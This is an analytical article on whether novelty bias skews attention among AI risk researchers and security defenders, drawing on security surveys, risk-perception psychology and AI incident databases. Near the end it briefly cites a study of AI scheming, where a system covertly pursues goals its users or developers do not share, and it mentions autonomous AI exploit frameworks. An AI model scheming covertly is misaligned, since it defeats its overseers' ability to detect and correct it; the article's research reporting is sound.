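# Whether novelty bias misdirects attention among AI risk researchers and defenders

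## What the charge says and how it could be tested

Novelty bias is the error of giving a threat more attention than its expected harm and the value of working on it justify, because the threat is new or striking. Critics accuse both AI risk researchers, who study harms from artificial intelligence, and defenders, who range from security chiefs to analysts and protect organisations' computer systems. They say both groups dwell on dramatic AI threats, such as a system that escapes human control or an attack that software plans and carries out alone, and neglect common, familiar threats that cause many recorded incidents, such as fraud, stolen passwords and unpatched software.

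The opposite error is familiarity bias, which means giving a threat too little attention because nothing like it has happened yet. An organisation that budgets only for the kinds of attack it suffered last year risks making this error.

"Attention" covers what people rank first, what they write about, what they staff and what they pay for, and these can differ. A security chief may name AI attacks as the top worry in a survey and still spend most of the budget on passwords and patches, so a finding about worries does not establish how budgets are spent.

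### The charge in security

Luke McNamara, deputy chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, made the security version of the charge in late 2025. In an interview for Computer Weekly's *Google: Don't get distracted by AI*, he called the role of AI in current attacks "overemphasised". He said AI had played no part in some of the most damaging breaches. He advised security chiefs to focus on the theft of login credentials and attacks on equipment at the edge of a network, such as the gateways staff use to connect from home.

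Government officials have made the same argument. CyberScoop reported that Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division told a conference in March 2026 not to "worry about the speed and capability" of AI attacks, and said that attention to the basics would help prevent the intrusion itself. *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reports that he repeated the advice in September and named identity management and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) among those basics. In CIO Dive's copy of the article, a director at the US National Security Agency adds that "AI can't outrun the basics". The speakers did not dismiss AI, though. A threat researcher at Cisco described state-backed groups that use AI-generated video to pass job interviews and get hired by the companies they target.

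Critics rely on figures like those from Splunk, a company that sells security software. In its 2024 survey, security leaders worried about AI-powered attacks more often than any other type. But when asked what they had experienced that year, 52% reported data breaches, 49% business email compromise (fraud through a hijacked or imitated work account) and 49% system compromise. Splunk adds that stolen, weak or default passwords are behind 81% of the leaks that result from attacks, and concludes that priorities are out of balance.

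That contrast is weaker than it looks. A single event can be both "AI-powered" and a "data breach", since the first term describes how the attacker works and the second describes what the victim lost. A company that pays a fraudulent invoice can rarely tell whether a language model wrote the email. Worries about the coming year also need not match experience from the past one.

The password example is also out of date. According to TechTarget's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the exploitation of software flaws has overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a victim's network, accounting for 31% of attacks, up from 20% in 2024. Unpatched software is as familiar a problem as weak passwords, so this change doesn't weaken the critics' argument.

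### The charge in AI safety

The best-known statement of the charge in AI safety is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. It answers a May 2023 declaration in which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They argue that alarm about a rogue superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans that acts against them, would draw effort away from addressing surveillance, biased decision systems, lost jobs and, "perhaps foremost", people who use AI to manipulate other people. Their reasons are that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to.

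Richards and colleagues object to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though they do not want research on it to stop. They also reject reasoning they compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If someone treats an outcome as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, and risks can no longer be weighed against each other.

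Fraud is the natural test case for this version of the charge, since it is common and does not require superintelligent AI. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that AI developers and researchers describe with the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the recorded harms, and the paper concludes that both groups paid them little attention. The neglect is not total, since UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI models, has measured how much these models help would-be fraudsters. It found that current text-based models provide "limited operational uplift", but it did not test generated voices, images or video, on which many newer scams depend.

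The data from Rao and colleagues also do not show that rogue AI took the place of fraud. Researchers instead emphasized socioeconomic and environmental harm, one of the least dramatic topics, far more than the news did. It made up 18% of the risks they listed but 4% of the incidents in the news.

### Newness, drama, severity and rarity

Critics often treat four properties of a threat as one. Newness is how recently the threat appeared. Drama is how vivid it is and how concentrated it is in a single moment. Severity is how much harm one event does, and rarity is how seldom the event occurs. Only newness and drama can produce novelty bias. Severe threats deserve more attention and rare ones less, though a rare threat can be severe enough to deserve attention anyway.

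Help Net Security's *The breaches everyone gets hit by (and how to stop them)* shows how easy it is to confuse the terms. It repeats the idea that humans are wired to overweight "rare, dramatic events", and gives the example that drowning in a swimming pool is roughly 7,000 times as likely as dying in an air crash. The comparison works because both outcomes are one death, so only their frequency differs. The same reasoning does not apply to computer security, where one event may cost a hundred thousand times as much as another.

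Fraud can be severe without being dramatic. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes cyberattacks as "episodic and visible" and AI-enabled fraud as a continuous loss of money across millions of transactions. The customer authorises each payment, no system fails, and the total can grow large even if no single day's losses would make the news.

*Brainrot* (2026) examines deskilling (the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI) and addiction to chatbots. These harms are about as new as AI-driven hacking, but they arrive slowly and make poor headlines. The paper reviews industry initiatives and publication trends and finds both concerns "distinctly underplayed". If newness alone attracted attention, they should have received plenty. This suggests that drama attracts more attention than newness does, though one case cannot establish the point.

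Even the word "new" needs a careful definition. In October 2026 OpenAI's models discovered flaws in PHP, a 30-year-old programming language. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems* that the flaws had been there for more than a decade. The threat could count as new because AI models found the flaws, or as old because of the flaws' age.

### Expected loss and marginal value

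A critic who says a threat gets too much attention needs a standard for the right amount. One candidate is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the ISO 31000 standard for risk management advises organisations to rank risks by expected loss and then allocate effort in proportion to it.

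But proportional effort can waste money because it ignores what the effort achieves. The next decision should depend on marginal value, which is how much harm the next unit of money or effort would prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender has $1 million left to spend and faces two threats.

| Invented example | Common threat | Rare threat |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 incidents a year | 1% chance each year |
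| Harm per event | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $100 million |
| Harm prevented if the $1 million cuts the common loss by 10% or the rare loss by 2% | $5 million | $2 million |
| Harm prevented if the percentages are the other way round | $1 million | $10 million |

With the original percentages, the million dollars is better spent on the common threat, even though the rare threat's expected loss is twice as large. Spending it all on the common threat would prevent $5 million of harm. Splitting it in proportion to expected loss would send two thirds to the rare threat and prevent only $3 million, assuming the harm prevented from each threat is proportional to the money spent on it.

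Swapping the percentages reverses the answer, and this could happen in practice. A company that already has strong logins and fast patching may get little from spending another million on them, while the first million spent on a neglected danger may buy several cheap precautions. Because the rare threat's expected loss is double the common one's, the million is better spent on the rare threat if the percentage by which it cuts that loss is more than half the percentage by which it would cut the common threat's loss.

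The answer is just as sensitive to the probability. If the reductions stay at 10% and 2% but the yearly chance of the catastrophe rises from 1% to 2.5%, the two uses of the money come out equal at $5 million. Above 2.5%, spending on the rare threat is the better use. Ten years without the event would barely help distinguish these probabilities, because that outcome is 90% likely if the yearly chance is 1% and 78% likely if it is 2.5%. A critic and a researcher could therefore accept every entry in the incident record and still disagree about where the money should go.

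Real estimates of marginal value are scarce, but Saeri and colleagues come close to one. They asked 272 AI experts for the probability that various AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, the average answer was 21.5% if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The difference suggests that effort on this risk is worthwhile, but the scenario didn't specify what those efforts would cost, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a risk with a higher starting probability has more room to fall.

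### What a critic has to show

The charge of novelty bias therefore breaks into three claims, and a critic needs all of them.

1. Attention departs from expected harm.
2. The departure follows newness or drama, and not severity, trend or neglect by others.
3. Moving attention would prevent more harm.

The obvious way to test whether attention departs from expected harm is to compare a measure of attention with a measure of harm, for example surveys of defenders with breach statistics, research papers with recorded attacks, or budgets with losses. Incident counts are an imperfect measure of harm because they omit unreported incidents and count minor and disastrous ones equally. For threats with no recorded incidents, the only evidence is forecasts and expert estimates, which may come from people who share the bias being tested.

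The choice of attention measure can also determine whether a risk looks neglected or overrated. *Brainrot* finds that the field's publications underplay the effects of over-reliance on AI, which makes the topic look neglected. But when Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to pick three top concerns, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 risks. It ranked only twentieth by rated severity, so the experts' concern makes it look overrated.

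Novelty is only one possible cause of a mismatch. People may also focus on a threat because a single event would be ruinous or because the threat is growing fast. A year after McNamara's interview, Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response arm, Mandiant, reported AI-powered attacks at machine speed, including a framework that exploited known flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). A defender who had prepared for such attacks in 2025 may have read the trend correctly.

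Another innocent explanation is division of labour. An AI researcher may leave fraud to banks and the police because they already work on it. Rao and colleagues offer a further explanation, that misuse is hard for researchers to anticipate because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. Experiments can separate such causes by changing how new or vivid a threat appears while keeping its stated harm the same. Comparisons across real threats can also separate them, though less cleanly, provided they include dull new threats and dramatic old ones.

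Testing the claim that moving attention would prevent more harm requires evidence about what effort achieves and what it displaces. This evidence could come from trials of particular defences, spending records, and experiments that test whether hearing about catastrophe lowers people's concern for present harms. Richards and colleagues more or less assume displacement because attention is finite. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found this assumption largely unsupported. They argue that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", and that legislators kept passing laws about deepfakes while the debate about extinction grew. They also acknowledge that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk may exist. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

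Trade-offs also shrink when one remedy works against both threats. The framework that Google reported broke in through flaws that already had patches. Installing patches faster reduces losses from both ordinary criminals and autonomous software, so a defender doesn't have to choose which threat to spend money on.

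## Psychological studies of how people and experts judge risk

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), a study of how Americans judged the likelihood of different causes of death, strongly influenced the idea that people overrate striking dangers. It covered 41 causes, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to disease as a whole, which killed 1.7 million people there a year. In the first experiment, 111 University of Oregon students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

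The students picked the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%, where guessing would give 50%. They usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some errors were large. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose it, and on average they thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed 20 times as many.

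### Rare causes and dramatic causes

In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants the true death toll for one cause and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from each of the other 40. The table shows some average answers from the group that was told that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 people a year. The last column compares each answer with a curve the researchers fitted to all the estimates, which shows the typical estimate for a cause with that death toll.

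| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by the typical answer for a cause that common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.8 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
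| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

These answers contain two separate errors. One is that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, with the switch at about 800 deaths a year. This flattening of the scale affects dull and dramatic causes alike. It may come partly from anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number one sees. A second group, which started from the figure of 1,000 annual deaths by electrocution, gave lower estimates than the first group for most causes.

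The other error remains after allowing for the flattening. Participants estimated homicide deaths at less than half the real toll, but that was still twice their typical estimate for a cause that common. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the causes above the curve were mostly sensational, while those below it, such as diabetes and stroke, were "quiet killers". Only this second error resembles the one critics of AI safety and security describe, because flattening would lead people to overrate a rare threat even if it were boring.

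Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the second error with the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People who use it judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Suicide killed more people than homicide, but the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported almost ten times as many deaths by homicide as by suicide, so its readers would recall more homicides.

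Learning about the bias made little difference. In the last experiment, the researchers showed students earlier participants' wrong answers and asked them to do better. They also explained to one group how publicity and vividness distort judgment. About 54% of that group's answers came closer to the truth, compared with 52% in a group that got no explanation. If professionals are similar, a security chief who has read about novelty bias may be no less prone to it.

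### Whether drama distorts estimates

Newspaper coverage may help explain why people misjudge risks. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a survey of two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. With the true death rates held constant, the correlation between people's estimates and the deaths reported was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. The three psychologists warned that this did not establish the direction of causation, since public opinion also influences what newspapers print.

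The evidence for a distortion in people's own estimates has since weakened. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data and two newer datasets from Germany and Switzerland that used the same causes of death. He used the original researchers' descriptions to classify 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, then checked whether each ranked higher in press coverage or in people's estimates than in the death statistics.

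Media coverage favoured dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates favoured them only in the American data. With the three datasets combined, the results were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to the estimates as if it did. The number of deaths people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur concludes that people discount examples they know only from the media.

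The newer datasets in this reanalysis had only 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur had helped to collect both. He also compared ranks, which can miss errors in the size of estimates that don't change their order. However, eight further datasets recorded estimates but not media coverage, and most of them also gave no sign that people overestimate dramatic causes.

The critics could still be right, because the result concerns how many deaths people think a cause produces, and someone can know that number and still worry more about something else. Pachur himself notes that the media may influence which problems the public cares about. Acquaintances' experiences also provide a check only on harms that have happened to them. People can learn about scams from friends who have lost money to one, but they can't learn about rogue superintelligence this way because it has killed no one. Press coverage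 and fiction might therefore matter more for such a threat, though none of these datasets tested one.

A more basic reason not to treat the 1978 study as evidence of novelty bias is that Lichtenstein and colleagues deliberately left obscure and unfamiliar causes of death off their list. The list included dramatic causes such as tornadoes, floods and murder, but these are among the oldest dangers.

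### Dread, the unknown and newness

The same group of psychologists studied newness in a separate line of work on what people mean when they call something risky. They called their method the psychometric paradigm. It began with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff and colleagues, 1978). Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated that study with nearly the same wording in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

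Participants first ranked 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming and nuclear power, by their risk to society. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Then they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether personal skill can avert it, whether it is new, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether it inspires dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

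Many of the nine scales overlap. For example, people also tend to see risks they consider voluntary as controllable and well understood. The researchers therefore averaged the ratings and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that can account for the correlations among many measures. Two factors were enough to account for the correlations among the nine scales.

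The first factor is dread. In the 1978 study, a risk scored high on dread if people thought that it could kill many at once, that a mishap would certainly be fatal, and that it provoked a gut reaction of fear. The second factor, the unknown, combined newness with being involuntary, slow to take effect, and poorly understood by scientists and by those exposed. People rated newness by judging whether risks were "new and novel ones, or old and familiar ones". This wording mixes recency with familiarity, so a recent danger that people meet every day has no natural place on the scale.

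Dread mattered more than newness. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein call it the most important factor for lay people in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same researchers could predict the average risk judgments of students and League members almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, without needing the newness ratings. They used ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

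Nuclear power shows why newness and dread are hard to separate. Participants in *Rating the Risks* placed it at or near the bad end of every scale, as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. Students and League members ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 items. Because it rated badly on every scale, it is impossible to tell from a single survey which of these qualities caused the fear.

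When Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed 83 Americans in August 2013, commercial nuclear power was several decades old but still had the second-highest risk score of the 30 items, behind handguns. If people had feared it mainly because it was new, its ranking should have fallen as the technology aged. The comparison is imperfect, because the participants came from a different population and the Fukushima accident had happened two years earlier. But the ranking of the whole list had hardly changed since the 1970s, and dread had become more influential.

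High dread does not prove that people are mistaken, either. Almost 40% of those surveyed for *Rating the Risks* expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one. That was far more pessimistic than the government's Reactor Safety Study, which had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. But Slovic and colleagues report that an official review later concluded the study had understated its uncertainty. Part of what looks like an emotional reaction was a belief about severity, which is a legitimate reason to pay attention.

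Paying extra attention to an unfamiliar event can also be defended. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed the industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that such an accident has a large effect because it provides information about possible future trouble. The first successful attack of a new kind can multiply a risk estimate based on guesswork, whereas one more phishing email barely changes an estimate based on thousands of them. Studying a new attack closely for this reason is not novelty bias, even if the attack did little damage.

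### How much newness explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argues in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the psychometric model explains only about 20% of the variance in individual ratings. He also concludes that availability and other mental shortcuts explain only a small part of perceived risk. His own model uses a person's attitude to the hazard, general sensitivity to risk and specific fears, and it seems to explain well over 30–40% of the variance. Adding a measure of how "unnatural" a risk seems also improves the psychometric model considerably.

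A figure of 20% and the correlation of 0.95 can both be right, because averaging hides disagreement between people. Suppose individual ratings have 100 units of variance, of which a model accounts for 20 and personal quirks that are independent of one another account for 80. Averaging the ratings of 40 people divides the variance from quirks by 40, leaving 2 units, but doesn't change the model's 20. The model now explains 20 units out of 22, or 91%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

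Averages are relevant to the claim that a whole profession leans towards dramatic threats, since individual quirks largely cancel out in a large group. They provide little evidence about whether dread or newness explains a particular researcher's priorities.

In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) reviews several decades of work and concludes that novelty "carries little weight in risk perception". He also argues that dread has been measured badly and has little explanatory power, and that agreement among the studies does not show their method is valid, since most of them used the same one. Slovic and colleagues, who support the psychometric model, accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk, and that asking people how similar two hazards are can produce a different picture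 from asking them to rate each hazard on fixed scales.

The evidence that novelty bias generally shapes how people perceive risk is therefore weak. There is better evidence that dread does, though Sjöberg disputes even this. Dread resembles what this debate calls drama, so critics of AI safety and security would have a stronger case if they argued that frightening scenarios, rather than new ones, attract too much attention.

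Another limitation of the studies is that they measured only how risky people think something is, and professionals can pay attention to a threat for other reasons. A security analyst may study a new kind of attack because it is interesting or would make a good conference talk, while still rating stolen passwords as the bigger danger. Surveys of perceived risk would not detect this.

### Underrating what has not happened

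Availability can also make people underrate a danger. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living and working on flood plains in the early 1960s and called them "very much prisoners of their experience". These people treated the largest flood they had recently seen as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about, and had trouble imagining one that had never occurred. Similarly, purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade.

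The same mental shortcut predicts both novelty bias and familiarity bias. It makes people overrate a threat when examples come to mind easily and underrate it when they do not. A threat with no history has no remembered examples, which should make it seem unlikely, but detailed discussion can supply imagined ones. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who drew attention to remote dangers in their own research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The public first praised them for their responsibility. Then speculation spread, and for much of the debate people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

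The psychologists saw the same difficulty with nuclear waste. An engineer who explains why each of a dozen possible leaks is improbable may leave listeners thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. AI risk researchers are more exposed to this effect than most people because their job includes describing ways a system could cause a disaster.

Leaving possibilities out has the reverse effect. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures each one caused. Students who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Failures from those branches now belonged under "other", so that category should have risen to 46.8%. The second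 group put it at 14%, having noticed only a small part of what was missing.

A risk assessment that lists only the kinds of attack an organisation has already suffered can lead to the same mistake, because readers are likely to underestimate everything grouped under "other".

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked people to choose between gambles. Some people read the odds, and others had to learn them by drawing sample outcomes. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than stated, while those who drew samples chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they really were.

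Arithmetic accounts for part of this gap. If someone samples a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss 15 times, the loss will come up 1.5 times on average, but there is a 55% chance that it will come up once or not at all. The few people who see it three or four times raise the average. More than half see the loss less often than its true rate, so they can underestimate the risk even if they remember every outcome perfectly.

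If these results apply to professional work, defenders and AI risk researchers should tend to make opposite errors. Defenders who learn from their own organisation's incidents are like the people who sampled, and will probably underrate rare attacks. Researchers who work from written scenarios and stated probabilities are like the people who read the odds, and may give rare outcomes too much weight.

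Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI have made their own lists of biases that could lead people to underrate it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted one in 2018 and later published it as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Critch chose five effects that had held up well in repeated experiments, and applied them to the teams that build AI systems:

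- **Illusion of control:** people overestimate their power over events, so developers may trust too much in their ability to control a system.
- **Scope insensitivity:** intuitive judgments barely respond to orders of magnitude, so a million deaths may not feel much worse than a thousand.
- **Escalation of commitment:** groups put more effort into a failing plan because they have already invested in it. Software teams seem especially prone to this.
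- **Mere exposure:** people come to like what they see often, so developers may feel that a system is safe because they work with it every day.
- **Optimism bias:** people think that they are less at risk than their peers.

The psychological effects have considerable support. For mere exposure, Critch cites a review of 208 experiments. Applying them to AI is conjecture, because none of the experiments tested AI developers judging their own systems. The list is also selective. Critch looked for biases that impair the assessment of AI risk and focused on those that lead people to underestimate it, because overestimating the risk did not appear to be holding back AI development. Critch does acknowledge that scope insensitivity can cause errors in both directions.

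Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligent AI, discusses a wider range of biases in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), including scope insensitivity, overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. The conjunction fallacy is the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it, and it can make an elaborate disaster scenario seem more likely than it is. Lists of biases are poor evidence of whether people overestimate or underestimate a risk overall, because a critic and a researcher can each pick the biases that would explain why the other is wrong.

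### Whether experts judge better

Laboratory findings about students would have little bearing on AI risk researchers or defenders if experts were immune to these errors, and early evidence seemed to suggest that they were. *Rating the Risks* compared estimates of annual deaths for 25 of its 30 items with how risky each group thought the items were. The correlation was 0.92 for experts, but 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for members of a local club and 0.50 for students. The experts' judgments were not related to any of the nine characteristics, including newness and dread.

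Those figures suggest that the experts took "risk" to mean the number of people who die each year, while lay people also considered other things, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. The figures do not show that the experts were more accurate. Slovic and colleagues report that when researchers asked lay people about annual deaths, the answers were somewhat like the technical estimates, so part of the gap came from the two groups' different definitions of "risk".

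The same ambiguity affects arguments about AI. A critic who ranks threats by recorded losses and a researcher who ranks them by their worst possible outcomes will disagree even if they expect the same events.

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public, and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also correlate with judgments of risk. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe) reports that only one earlier study had tested accuracy, with a mixed group of 15 experts.

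Sjöberg goes further and argues that experts perceive risk in much the same way as the public, except that they rate the risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller than the public does.

This exception could matter a great deal here. Security chiefs are responsible for managing phishing, weak passwords and unpatched software. If responsibility makes those threats seem smaller, they could neglect them just as critics say, without being attracted to anything new. The same tendency would make an AI company's staff more likely to underrate the danger of its systems, including the catastrophic risks that critics think receive too much attention. Sjöberg's work did not cover either profession, so both applications are guesses.

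Technical experience only partly protects against the other errors. Slovic and colleagues report that car mechanics with about 15 years' experience took the same test with the incomplete diagram. They assigned 21.5% of failures to "all other problems", which was closer than the students came but less than half the correct 44.1%. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

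In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that invalid probability judgments are common in fields where experts lack relevant data or do not find out how their predictions turned out. A security team can count how many staff clicked on a fake phishing email last month, and an AI researcher can test how often a model helps with a fraudulent request. Neither gets comparable feedback on a kind of attack or catastrophe that has never happened, so years of experience should improve their estimates of common threats far more than their estimates of unprecedented ones.

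## What incident records count and what they miss

Critics who compare the attention AI risks receive with recorded harm usually rely on three public collections: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. All three draw largely on news reports, and journalists prefer striking or unusual events. The collections may therefore have the same bias that critics want to use them to measure.

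### How the three collections work

| Collection | How entries get in | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors submit reports and human editors review them | Alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system | 1,460 incidents |
| AIAAIC | Curators add entries by hand | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 1,478 entries |
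| OECD monitor | Language models sort clusters of news articles | Incidents, and separately hazards that could plausibly lead to one | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The size of AIAAIC comes from a sample in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes AIAAIC's method. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the other sizes and explains how the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor work.

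The AI Incident Database's 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read. The OECD monitor depends less on individual readers, but its software processes news in four-day windows, so it can count a follow-up article a week later as a second incident. The monitor also lets through trend pieces that describe no particular event.

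These details can greatly change a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to combine the collections. It includes only those OECD entries in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and it uses language models to group records of the same event. The result is 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone, so a researcher who used only the two hand-curated collections would miss about two thirds of the total. Some duplicates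 probably remain, because the models were instructed to keep records separate when a match was uncertain.

Companies add little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 of the incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved, and found only 33 (1.7%) reported there. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

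### Whether news coverage distorts the record

Newer studies find that news coverage still favors dramatic deaths, as Slovic and colleagues found in two American newspapers. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, describes a study of 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020. The study found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which is about 11,600 times as many articles per death.

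This is strong evidence that the news favours dramatic and rare events, but not that it favours new kinds of threat. Our World in Data suggests that the news neglects heart disease because it is not new, but "new" here means that each murder provides a fresh headline, even though murder is an old danger.

An AI incident must pass six filters to enter a collection, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The collection must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Small differences at each stage multiply. To use invented numbers, if a dramatic incident had a 90% chance of passing each filter and a dull one had a 50% chance, the collection would record 53% of the dramatic incidents and less than 2% of the dull ones. Mengesha and colleagues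 think that acute, dramatic and novel harms to vocal English-speaking victims are among the most likely to be recorded.

Newness could also distort trends in incident records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that people report more incidents when AI is attracting attention, but each incident may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It describes underreporting as probably the larger problem. If so, recorded cases of one kind of fraud could fall while the fraud was spreading.

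Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a news-based record can be checked against a mandatory one, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to at most 0.20. The comparison is imperfect because the database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, while the state's records include minor collisions. Even so, the database was a poor guide to the trend for one of the best-documented kinds of AI accident.

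News coverage can also leave out threats that worry AI risk researchers. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not share. It argues that news-based collections are likely to miss such cases because most are technical and kill nobody. The records could therefore undercount both routine fraud and early signs that people are losing control of AI systems.

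How this affects the charge of novelty bias depends on which threats are compared. If researchers emphasise dramatic threats even more than the news does, the true imbalance is probably larger than it appears. But in the comparison by Rao and colleagues, researchers emphasised socioeconomic and environmental harm, which is often slow and diffuse, so the error there may be in the record rather than in the researchers' emphasis.

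### How the most common harm changes with the source

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a much larger collection, with 54,386 incidents, by using software to search hundreds of millions of news records and group reports of the same event. The most frequent category, at 19.8%, is AI that fails at its task or behaves unreliably. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18.2%, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation for 11.8%.

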